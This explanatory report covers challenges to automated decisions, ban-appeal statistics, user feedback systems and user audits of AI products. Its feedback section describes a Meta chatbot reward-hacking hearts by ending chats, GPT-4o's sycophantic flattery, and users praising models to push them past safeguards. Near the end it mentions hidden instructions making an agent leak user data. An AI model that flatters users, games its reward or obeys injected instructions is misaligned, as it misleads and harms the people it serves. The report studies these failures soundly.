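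The last kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make arbitrary choices during training, so two models can have the same overall accuracy and still disagree about one person. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, if the data are correct:

chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong about this person ≥ the smaller of the share that approve and the share that refuse

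If 70 of 100 such models refuse the applicant and 30 approve him, at least 30 must be wrong, whichever answer is correct. This is a good reason for a person to review his case, but a weaker reason to reverse the refusal, because the 30 approvals may be the mistakes. Even if all 100 models agreed, they could all be making the same error.

Wrong data can therefore meet the standard for overturning a decision, while disagreement between models more naturally meets the standard for starting a review. Supplying all this evidence would cost the bank money and might expose trade secrets. In reply, the researchers question whether a bank should automate the decision at all if it cannot support a meaningful challenge.

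### Legal rights in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can at least obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The company normally has one month to respond. The article does not specify what evidence is enough to reverse a decision.

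A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on the computer's result. Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union have strengthened the position of people in this situation:

- **SCHUFA (December 2023):** A credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Splitting the work between an agency and a bank does not necessarily avoid the law.
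- **Dun & Bradstreet (February 2025):** A person is entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data. A complex formula is not enough, and a company cannot refuse automatically by claiming a trade secret.

The second case began when someone in Austria was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court suggested that it might be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation often cannot prove that the original decision was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR should also entitle people to test other inputs and learn whether similar models disagree, but none of the rulings they cite confirms this reading.

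The EU's AI Act adds rights and duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. These systems include AI that assesses whether people are creditworthy, but not AI that detects financial fraud (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the duties.

| Provision | What it offers the loan applicant | Applies from |
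|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Human intervention and a right to contest a fully automated decision | Already in force |
| AI Act Article 86 | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| AI Act Article 26(11) | Notice that the bank uses a high-risk AI system to make or assist the decision | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | Oversight by trained people who can disregard or override the AI | 2 December 2027 |

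The human-oversight duty requires providers to design systems that people can supervise, and deployers such as banks to appoint competent supervisors. A supervisor might stop a bad decision before the applicant hears of it, but the duty does not give the applicant a right to appeal.

Article 86 can cover decisions that Article 22 does not, because it also applies when a person makes the final decision based on the AI's output. It gives the applicant a right to an explanation but not to a reversal.

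The new timetable, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. It does not mention Article 86, which is in a different chapter and therefore formally kept its original date of 2 August 2026.

Article 86 may still have little effect before December 2027, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk has been postponed. A bank could argue that, until that rule applies, it has no high-risk system to explain. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit assessment, and that lawmakers could have postponed the article too. The text supports both arguments, and a court may have to choose between them.

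The amended Article 111 creates a second gap, for existing systems. If a high-risk system was on the market before the new date, the Act covers its operators only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that installs its system in 2027 and leaves it largely unchanged could therefore stay outside these rules for years. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

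The delay to the notice duty also weakens Article 86, because someone who does not know that AI influenced a decision is unlikely to ask for an explanation of its role. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* lists the notice duty among those with a grace period.

The European Commission has also proposed amending the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that those changes were still under negotiation after the AI Act amendments became law. For now, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the strongest basis for contesting a fully automated refusal.

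### Appeals against Anthropic's account bans

Account bans provide some of the few public figures on how often challenges to an AI company succeed. Suppose the woman with high potassium uses Claude, and Anthropic bans her after mistaking her question about a fatal dose for a threat. To appeal, she has to log in with the banned account and fill out a form, according to Anthropic's help page. The company's Safeguards team can then investigate. She can still delete her account and request her data, though Anthropic may restrict what she can export.

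This process lets her appeal to a reviewer. The page gives no deadline for a reply, and it warned of longer waits after a recent launch. It also doesn't promise to show her the message or evidence that led to the ban, so she might have to guess which of her questions caused it.

Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for July to December 2025. The table compares these figures with those for July to December 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and the first half of 2026.

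| | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.1 million | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 36,000 | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Reversals | 1,500 | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.3% | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 4.2% | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Reversals as a share of bans | 0.14% | 0.12% | 0.37% |

The percentages are approximate because Anthropic rounds its figures and a reversal in January may concern an appeal from December. If many appeals are still pending, the success rate among completed ones is higher than these percentages.

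A reversal rate of 3.3% could mean that nearly all the bans were right. It could also mean that the reviewers missed most of the mistakes. Both of these invented cases fit the figures for late 2025:

| | Accurate bans | Weak review |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 52,000 | 52,000 |
| Appeals from wrongly banned users | 1,700 | 17,000 |
| Share of those mistakes that reviewers correct | 100% | 10% |
| Reversals | 1,700 | 1,700 |
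| Wrongly banned users who lose their appeal | 0 | 15,300 |

The figures also leave out mistakes that nobody appealed. About 1.4 million of the bans in late 2025 were not appealed. If only 1% of those were wrong, that would be another 14,000 mistakes, eight times the number of reversals. Some wrongly banned users may not have known about the form, and others may have switched to another chatbot. But many of the accounts could have belonged to spammers who open them in bulk and expect to lose them, so a low appeal rate is not evidence of a bad process either.

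In the first half of 2026, bans and appeals at Anthropic each rose almost eightfold, while reversals rose about 25-fold. The 398,000 appeals led to 42,000 reversals, compared with about 13,000 had the earlier rate held. Anthropic's published figures do not explain why a larger share of appeals succeeded. A faulty detection system might have banned many innocent users, or reviewers might have become better at recognising mistakes.

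Anthropic also does not separate automatic bans from those a person decided. The scale suggests heavy automation, since 11.4 million bans in six months is about 63,000 a day. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day. If each took ten minutes to review, that would require about 46 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week.

Anthropic could find out which explanation is right by having independent reviewers examine a random sample of bans, including ones that nobody appealed and ones that its own team upheld. The reviewers should not know the earlier result. The share of wrong bans in that sample would estimate the error rate, which the number of successful appeals cannot do.

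### Content moderation and health insurance

Appeals in other fields often have much higher success rates, but those rates combine decisions by AI with decisions by people. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, apart from small ones, to give users at least six months to complain after the platform removes their content or suspends their account. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, so platforms cannot leave them entirely to software. Users can also go to an outside dispute body, but its decisions do not bind the platform.

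According to the European Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases. That rate can't be applied to all moderation decisions, since people who take a dispute to an outside body probably persist because they have a strong case. The reviewers are also independent of the platform, unlike the team that handles Anthropic's appeals.

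The act requires platforms to tell a user whether they used automated means in a decision, which could make it possible to calculate separate success rates for decisions made with and without automation. The 52% figure does not separate the two. Anthropic publishes reports under the act, but they cover only certain features of Claude.ai, so they do not break down its worldwide bans.

KFF, a health-policy research organisation, has done two analyses of appeals against US health insurers. One covers Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of the standard government programme. The other covers plans sold through the federal website HealthCare.gov.

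| Decision | Share appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic account bans, July–December 2025 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Anthropic account bans, January–June 2026 | 3.5% | 10.6% |
| Medicare Advantage refusals to approve care in advance, 2023 | 11.7% | 81.7%, fully or partly |
| HealthCare.gov plans' refusals to pay in-network claims, 2023 | Under 1% | 44% |

The Medicare Advantage plans refused about 3.2 million requests in 2023. Appeals reversed roughly 306,000 of those refusals, and about 2.8 million went unchallenged. If people had appealed those too, and succeeded only a quarter as often as those who did appeal, another 577,000 refusals would have been overturned, almost twice as many as actually were. When few people appeal, many mistakes can go uncorrected even if most appeals succeed.

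The table is not enough to conclude that Anthropic's reviewers are worse than an insurer's, because the two kinds of appeal differ. In an insurance appeal, a doctor may add new evidence, such as a missing test result, that can justify a reversal even if the insurer reasoned correctly from the original file. A banned chatbot user may have nothing similar to add, since the company already holds the conversation. Insurers also have to follow legal rules on coverage and appeals, while an AI company mostly enforces terms it wrote itself.

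The figures cannot show whether AI makes more mistakes than people, because they do not identify which refusals involved an algorithm. In a class action filed in 2023, the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used an algorithm called nH Predict to end payment for older patients' care, and that more than 90% of the refusals patients appealed were reversed. UnitedHealth has denied that the tool makes coverage decisions. Even if the 90% figure is correct, it is not the algorithm's error rate, because the plaintiffs also estimate that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Measuring the error rate would require reviewing a random sample of the refusals that patients did not appeal as well.

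## What happens to feedback that users send?

Users appeal when they want a company to reverse a decision about them, and send feedback when they want it to improve the product. Few people send feedback, and those who do rarely learn what happened to it. Ratings also record what users like, which can differ from what is good for them. In April 2025, training based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks seems to have helped make ChatGPT flatter its users.

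### From a click to a product change

Suppose a chatbot recommends a salt substitute to the woman with high potassium, and her pharmacist warns her that it contains potassium. She can click thumbs down or look for a "Report" option, which some products keep in a separate menu. Several more steps have to happen before the next person with high potassium gets a safer answer.

Most of the products examined in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) gave users no indication of how the company would use their feedback, who would see it or what data would go with it. The table combines the paper's findings with what companies have disclosed elsewhere.

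| Step | What should happen to her report | What companies disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The product saves the rating with the answer and its context | Some detail, such as OpenAI's warning that a rating may share the whole conversation |
| Sorting | Software or staff separate a dangerous answer from a complaint about tone | The categories on the form, but rarely where each one leads |
| Human review | Someone with medical knowledge confirms the mistake | Little, though Google states how long it keeps reviewed feedback |
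| Training or repair | The company changes the model, a guardrail or the product | A few detailed accounts, mainly from OpenAI and Meta |
| Reply | She learns what the company found and changed | Often a brief confirmation at most |

A click on a rating button carries little information on its own. *Phase 1 DAP User Feedback*, GitLab's public design plan for rating buttons in its AI chat, adds only the type of rating and the time to the usage data GitLab already collects. A thumbs-down recorded this way would not show whether the answer was dangerous or just too long.

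### A comparison of 32 feedback tools

Frik and colleagues inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that eight had no tool for giving feedback on those features. They compared the other 32 on 16 dimensions, such as the position of the button, the categories offered and whether users could withdraw a rating. The 32 included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and six features from the online marketplace eBay.

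Next, 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, assessed 12 of the products. Each employee rated three products against 11 criteria on a four-point scale from "very poorly" to "very well", so each product had about six raters. The paper gives no average scores and reports only that dedicated AI tools and shopping features got similar ratings.

Many of the feedback tools were hard to find. Some appeared only when the user hovered over an answer or held a finger on it, and others were inside a menu. The wording was often unclear, with categories such as "Being lazy" and "overactive refusal". Forms also gave users little reason to respond, since a promise that feedback "will help improve the model" describes a benefit to the company.

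Some forms had no category for harmful, biased or offensive answers. Reporting a legal problem usually took more steps and involved far more text than giving other feedback. In products that had a privacy notice, it usually appeared only after the user clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, when the product might already have sent the rating.

The team then built a prototype form and tested it with 13 eBay users in the United States. Each imagined a problem with an AI feature, such as an inaccurate or offensive answer. When the problem seemed serious, some first looked for a report option or customer support because they thought the thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons were only for voting. A company that counts only thumbs-down clicks could therefore miss some of its most serious complaints.

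The tests also exposed problems with safety categories. Participants mostly took "unsafe" to mean physical danger, not harassment or bullying, and doubted they could recognise a legal or privacy violation. The final recommendations use broader terms.

| Part of the form | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Entry point | Visible thumbs up and down below the answer, with a label such as "Share feedback" |
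| Serious problems | A separate "Report a problem" option |
| Categories | Six to eight optional choices, including "Inappropriate or harmful" and "Other", with more than one allowed |
| Comments | An optional text box for details |
| Privacy | A short notice beside the "Submit" button, with a link to a page about feedback data |
| After sending | A thank-you message and 5 to 10 seconds to withdraw the feedback, but no promise of a personal reply |

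eBay had a large part in this work. It employs two of the four authors and funded the other two through a grant. It also reviewed the manuscript and made edits to protect confidential information, and it plans to use a version of the form. The researchers from outside the company ran the user tests to reduce bias. The 13 users were aged 36 to 70, and five of them used eBay's AI features less than once a year, so they may not represent people who rely on a chatbot every day.

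Frik and colleagues tested whether people understood the form, but not whether it produced more reports, more accurate ones or any repairs. Some evidence suggests that a redesign can change what people write. In *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 20 people completed one task with ChatGPT and another with a version that helped them give feedback. The added help led them to comment more often and more usefully, but the study did not track whether those comments influenced a later model.

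### Who sends feedback

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users gave a heart to about 0.1% of messages from Meta's AI chatbot. Sharma and colleagues cite an analysis that found feedback typed into the chat in about 39,000 of roughly a million ChatGPT conversations, or 4%. These comments were often as vague as "wrong". The two percentages are not comparable, because the first counts messages that received a heart and the second counts conversations with written comments. Neither measures how often users click thumbs-down or submit safety reports.

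Low response rates matter more because feedback doesn't come from a random sample of conversations. People can report only the mistakes they notice. Suppose a chatbot produces 1,000 broken tables and 1,000 wrong doses. If users notice 90% of the broken tables and 10% of the wrong doses, and report 1% of what they notice, the company gets nine complaints about tables and one about doses. It might reasonably conclude that tables are the bigger problem.

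People who send feedback may also differ from other users. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, most of whom had given feedback. More than three-quarters were aged 18 to 34, 63% were men, and 21% had worked in AI or a related field. Daily users were more likely to click thumbs up or down, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments, but both associations were weak. Among 78 respondents who had not given feedback, the most common reason was not knowing they could.

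These percentages describe early adopters. The researchers recruited some participants through AI forums and accepted other volunteers only if they had sent feedback, so the survey cannot be used to estimate what share of all users send feedback. ChatGPT also has far more users now than it did then.

Only 11% of the 152 people who had written comments reported hearing back from OpenAI. Nearly half neither agreed nor disagreed that the company had addressed their reasons for writing, perhaps because they had no way to tell.

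### Individual ratings and collective concerns

Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that ChatGPT's feedback form steers people towards judging how well a single answer performed. Each person rates one answer at a time and cannot discuss it with other users or revise the rating later. People wrote comments mainly to contribute to AI development, comment on their own use of the product, report faults or suggest features. Social and ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives.

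Suppose a kidney patients' association notices that a chatbot keeps recommending salt substitutes to its members. Each member can give a single answer a thumbs down, but the feedback form doesn't let the association describe the pattern or ask whether the chatbot should give such advice at all. Users can investigate patterns through organised testing, but they have to arrange it elsewhere. The form also excludes people who are affected by AI without using it, such as a clinic receptionist who deals with patients' AI booking agents.

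The survey does not prove that the form caused this focus on performance. People interested in technology may have cared most about technical faults regardless of the form. A company could test this by randomly showing some users a form with questions about effects on other people and comparing their comments with those of other users. Cooper and Zafiroglu want companies to go further and hold a continuing dialogue with the public about what AI products are for. A better form could support that, but the company would still decide which questions to ask.

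### What follow-up messages reveal

Many people who never click a feedback button still react in their next message. Someone who writes "Could you label the y-axis?" implies that the first chart was incomplete. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) counted such requests as feedback, along with corrections, rephrased questions and praise. They labelled 108 conversations by hand, including 34 from a collection of everyday ChatGPT use. In the everyday conversations, feedback, most of it negative, appeared in 30 of the 34 second messages and 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards.

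This is far above the 4% in the other analysis because Liu and colleagues used a broad definition and examined only messages after the first. The sample was also small. A person who asks for more detail may like the answer and be curious, so a company that treats every follow-up as a complaint would misread many conversations.

This feedback is difficult to detect automatically. With the best instructions Liu and colleagues gave it, GPT-4o-mini identified only 36% of the feedback they had labelled by hand. Newer models may do better, but they cannot detect the reaction of someone who closes the app.

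Praise is also hard to interpret. In a second collection, in which people compared chatbots, many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Users praised the model to encourage it to continue with something harmful. A company that trained its model to repeat every praised answer would reward those safeguard failures.

Complaints did not reliably improve answers either. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite unsatisfactory answers using the complaint, then compared the results with answers the same model wrote from scratch. An automatic judge that could see the complaint preferred the rewritten answer only 48% of the time. Training on rewritten answers helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

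### Training a model to earn hearts

In Meta's experiment, Han and colleagues followed feedback from a click to a changed product. They collected a million of the chatbot's messages, 100,000 of which had received a heart. They then trained a reward model, which scores the chatbot's answers during its training, to predict whether a message would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's scores closely matched changes in how often users gave hearts.

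The team then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions and tested each on at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 100,000 messages | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
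| 0 | About 100 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | About 110 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | About 128 | −16% | 2.8% |

The strongest version earned 28% more hearts, or 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. It also became more cheerful and sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had not finished. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so the model learned to end chats. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what its developers wanted.

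Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, which could matter most for someone in a crisis. The reward model also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals and was poor at telling true answers from false ones. Helpfulness and safety scores both fell in Han and colleagues' tests, although they write that their method maintained both. They recommend using hearts only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

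Meta had a commercial reason to choose hearts, because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. People may keep using a product because it is helpful or because they have come to depend on it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail a similar failure in a product that 500 million people used each week. The company says it uses several reward signals to score its models' answers during training. For the April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included changes to memory and more recent data.

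Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so their ratings probably made the sycophancy worse.

A small increase in the weight given to predicted user approval can make training favour a flattering answer over an honest one, even when the honest answer scores higher on the main signal. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on predicted approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval makes up 10% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.76 to 0.72. At 20%, the flattering answer wins by 0.74 to 0.72.

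Several checks failed to stop the update.

| Check before launch | Why it did not stop the update |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests of ability and behaviour | They generally looked good, but none that OpenAI used for launch decisions specifically tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | They focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | These users seemed to like the model |
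| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to users' approval |

The trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the training. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, training on those ratings makes the model flatter more, and a trial that counts the same kind of ratings then makes the new model look better. OpenAI overruled the expert testers, who were the more independent check.

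The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and other signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

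OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try models earlier, and announce even small updates, along with their known limitations. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to change its training methods and the model's standing instructions to steer the model away from flattery.

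OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a test that removed only the thumbs signal, so it is unknown how much that signal contributed. Meta's experiment is stronger evidence that training on approval can distort a chatbot, because the versions differed only in the weight given to hearts.

### Approval from people who may be harmed

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) also suggests that users can approve of answers that may harm them. The study used AI models to classify more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The aim was to find conversations in which Claude could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over their personal decisions. For example, Claude might agree with a user that strangers were spying on them, or write a complete break-up message for them to send.

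Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or moral judgements against their own values, and these users often expressed regret. Ratings may therefore help detect harm that users recognise, but users may overlook other harm or even rate those conversations positively.

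The raters were not typical users, and the classifiers made mistakes. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Even so, the results show that a high approval rate is not reliable evidence that a chatbot is harmless.

Companies do not have to train on raw ratings. The same researchers tested a scoring model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting the answers it scored highest did not much change how common responses of this kind were. The scoring model avoided the strong bias that user ratings might have introduced, but did not correct the problem.

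### Dishonest and organised feedback

Anyone who knows that ratings affect a model has a reason to manipulate them. A political group could mark down accurate answers it dislikes, or a business could praise answers that recommend its products. When feedback is scarce, a small group can have a large influence. If users give 1,000 honest heart ratings across a million messages, 200 coordinated accounts that each add one would supply a sixth of the total.

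Companies can limit the number of ratings per account, look for sudden surges and compare ratings with the judgements of trained reviewers. But a surge of complaints could come from a coordinated campaign or from a faulty update like GPT-4o's, and a filter that discards it automatically could hide a real emergency. A person should therefore investigate any surge before the company acts on the complaints or deletes them.

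Filtering is also imperfect. Han and colleagues tried to remove ratings that rewarded unsafe behaviour, but this reduced the bias only slightly. They kept the hostile examples and relied on a separate safety score during training. The score limits the damage if it covers the problem, but GPT-4o's launch tests show how easily a company can fail to check for a problem.

### Evidence that reports lead to repairs

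The GPT-4o rollback is evidence that user feedback can contribute to a quick fix, although OpenAI did not separate the effect of users' reports from that of its other monitoring. Feedback has also contributed to slower improvements. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that OpenAI used ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as untrue, along with other data, to reduce false statements in GPT-4. Neither case shows how often an individual report leads to a change.

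A company could publish the number of safety reports it receives, how many a person reviews, how many prove correct, how many it fixes and how long each step takes. It would also need to show that the fixes work, which takes more than one good answer because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. For the salt substitute, testers could ask the original question 100 times before and after the fix, then vary the wording and describe other patients who need to avoid potassium.

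Even then, the improvement might have come from a general model update. To measure the effect of acting on reports, the company could take 400 confirmed but minor errors and randomly choose 200 to repair first. If 20% of the first 200 still occurred a month later, compared with 50% of the 200 still waiting, the repairs would have reduced the rate by 30 percentage points. The company should not delay fixing dangerous errors for this experiment.

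The woman who reported the salt substitute would still not know the outcome. A company with a billion users may be unable to write to everyone, but it could give each safety report a reference number so that users like her could look up whether a reviewer had confirmed the error and when the company had fixed it. She could then ask the question again to check the fix.

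## Can users and outside researchers audit an AI product?

People can audit an AI product without seeing its code when they suspect a pattern that a feedback form cannot capture. Such audits have exposed faults that companies' own tests missed, but getting the faults fixed is harder than finding them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 36% of 264 AI companies had no channel for reporting a vulnerability.

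### How a user audit proceeds

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) collects 15 cases in which users investigated an algorithm they had encountered in daily life. It draws on four of these to identify the phases a user audit can go through, though many audits stop early. The table applies these phases to the kidney patients' association whose members keep getting advice to use salt substitutes.

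| Phase | What the association might do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | A member sees the bad advice while using the chatbot normally | Nobody recognises the danger |
| Spreading the word | She posts the answer, and other members try the same question | Users have nowhere to talk to one another |
| Testing an explanation | Members vary the question to learn when the advice appears | They share only the most striking answers |
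| Getting a response | The association asks the company for a fix | The company has no channel for such reports, or ignores them |

In the testing phase, members might suspect that the chatbot recommends a salt substitute when a question mentions blood pressure but not kidneys. They would first have to turn off the chatbot's memory, because it may already show that some of them have kidney disease. They could then ask the question 50 times without mentioning kidneys and 50 times mentioning them, and count the answers that recommend a salt substitute. If the counts are 30 and 2, the company learns what triggers the fault as well as that it exists.

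### Cropped faces on Twitter

The best-known case in Shen and colleagues' collection began in September 2020. A white Twitter user posted a picture of a video call with a Black colleague, and Twitter's software cropped the preview so that only the white man appeared. He swapped their positions in the picture and got the same result.

Thousands of people joined in. In one widely shared test, the US politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama were at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Someone suggested that the software might be selecting his red tie over Obama's blue one, but when users swapped the ties, the preview still showed McConnell. Others varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, or tried cartoon characters and dogs.

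Twitter had said it tested the software for bias before using it. After the audit, it said it would rely less on machine learning to crop pictures, give users more control, and make the preview match the published tweet. In 2021 it also invited the public to look for further biases in the cropping software through what it called an "algorithmic bias bounty".

Public tests like these can mislead if people post only the surprising results. Suppose the software had no bias and chose between the two faces at random each time. If 1,000 people each tried a picture and its mirror image, about 250 would see the lighter-skinned person chosen both times, and their posts alone would look like strong evidence of bias. Twitter users reduced this risk by posting counterexamples and testing rival explanations. Counting every test, including those with unsurprising results, would reduce it further.

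Stronger evidence does not reliably bring a user audit more public attention. In 2019, a user noticed that the same software had cropped out the heads of two women but not those of the two men beside them. Few people joined that audit, and it changed nothing. Business owners who believed that the review site Yelp hid good reviews of firms that refused to advertise attracted wide publicity and filed hundreds of lawsuits, but never proved their claim. Guests on Booking.com showed that a hotel with the lowest mark in every category still scored 2.5 out of 10, but hardly anyone heard about it. Yelp had a discussion forum and Booking.com did not, which may partly explain the difference in attention. Booking.com later lowered the minimum score to 1.

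### What users find that experts miss

Shen and colleagues describe a product team that spent many months removing racial and gender biases from image-captioning software. The team learned only after the launch that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. People who worshipped in these buildings could spot the mistake immediately, but the team had not thought to look for it.

*WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a website for organising user audits. The site shows AI-generated images from two prompts side by side, along with the harms other users have already examined. Users then fill in a report form on what they saw, why it could be harmful, and to whom. In the main study, 45 students at a US university used the site to test Stable Diffusion, an image generator.

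The students wrote 164 reports, 74% of which compared images from different prompts. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with pictures of "Pakistani people" until comparing them with pictures of "Indian people", which were much better quality.

Ten professional evaluators of generative AI, mostly at large US companies, then reviewed the reports. All of them found useful insights, and several particularly valued the explanations of who might be harmed. But dozens of reports were hard to interpret, and some reviewers wanted severity ratings. The reviewers did not work on the product being tested, so the study does not show whether any report led to a fix.

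Deng and colleagues conclude that users found previously undetected biases. This is plausible but weakly tested, because no experts audited the same model for comparison. The students' reports also had gaps. Of the 205 labels they used for affected groups, 37% concerned race and 32% gender, and no report combined disability with education, for example.

Checking reports by majority vote could make these gaps worse. Deng and colleagues asked 84 online workers to review the reports, and on average about 80% of them understood why the writer considered an output harmful. In a few cases, every researcher understood the harm but most of the workers did not. They suspect that few workers belonged to the same groups as the writers of these reports. A company that discarded such reports would lose the knowledge it had asked users to provide.

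### AI assistance for human auditors

Later tools use AI to suggest tests and write reports. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 students to find faults in an AI shopping assistant, such as unsafe advice. Each student had 12 minutes without help and 12 minutes with AI tools that proposed messages to send, flagged possible failures and drafted the report.

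With the AI's help, the students' average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Each student also tried more types of approach, 3.3 on average instead of 2.5. However, the group had already covered every type without help, so the AI spread known ideas among more people. Some students said its suggestions had narrowed their later thinking. If every auditor used the same AI, the group could lose some of the variety that makes user audits valuable, though the experiment did not test this.

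The higher success rate is also uncertain because the students decided for themselves what counted as a success, and the AI influenced their judgement. It flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges. In 96% of those, the students recorded the same type of failure, yet they counted only 51 of the 310 exchanges as successes. Many may have accepted the AI's label without agreeing that anything serious had happened. Of the 160 reports from sessions with AI drafting, they submitted 150 unchanged.

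Four specialists in responsible AI reviewed the results. They wanted to know how many tests had failed as well as how many had succeeded, and whether they could rerun a successful test after a repair. They also wanted to evaluate the AI auditing tools, since these may have the same blind spots as the models they test. Three of the paper's eight authors work at eBay, and all four specialists work in online retail, so other industries may have different needs.

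### Where outsiders can report a fault

An outside tester has several formal channels, and they accept different things.

| Channel | What it accepts | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure programme | Flaws in one company's products | The company investigates privately |
| Bug bounty | Flaws within a scope the company sets | The company may also pay the reporter |
| Coordination body, such as CERT | Flaws that may affect several companies | Staff contact the companies concerned |
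| Public incident database | Mostly events that have already caused harm | Editors review and publish the case |

These channels grew out of computer security, and many are still poorly suited to reports about AI behaviour. Piao and colleagues found that only 18% of the 264 companies mentioned AI risks in their disclosure policies. Those that did most consistently accepted reports of problems such as unauthorised access to data, and most often excluded hallucinations (false statements by a model) and jailbreaks (ways to get around its safeguards). Yet most public AI incidents concerned harmful or false content. A company's rules could therefore exclude the association's report about salt substitutes even if it is important to patients.

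OpenAI (2026) addressed part of this gap on 25 March by opening a Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that are not security vulnerabilities. It covers, for example, hidden instructions that make an agent leak a user's data. SecurityWeek reports rewards of up to $7,500 for serious problems that the tester can reproduce consistently. OpenAI decides whether to pay and how much.

There are few public figures on results. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI's older security bounty rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and the launch of the safety programme, or about 12 a month. That count covers security flaws, not harmful advice, and does not show how many reports OpenAI received, rejected or fixed.

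The AI Incident Database, which takes submissions from journalists, users and researchers, contained 1,130 incidents by the end of 2024. It can help people find earlier cases and recognise patterns, but people cannot use it to measure how often AI causes harm, because it misses failures that nobody noticed.

### The proposal for shared flaw reporting

In March 2025, 34 specialists in AI, law, security and policy proposed a common system. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise its main parts:

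- **A standard report** would identify the system, describe the flaw and explain how to reproduce it. For faulty answers, it would also state how often they appear.
- **Legal protection**, or a safe harbour, would commit companies not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.
- **Flaw bounties** would cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security.
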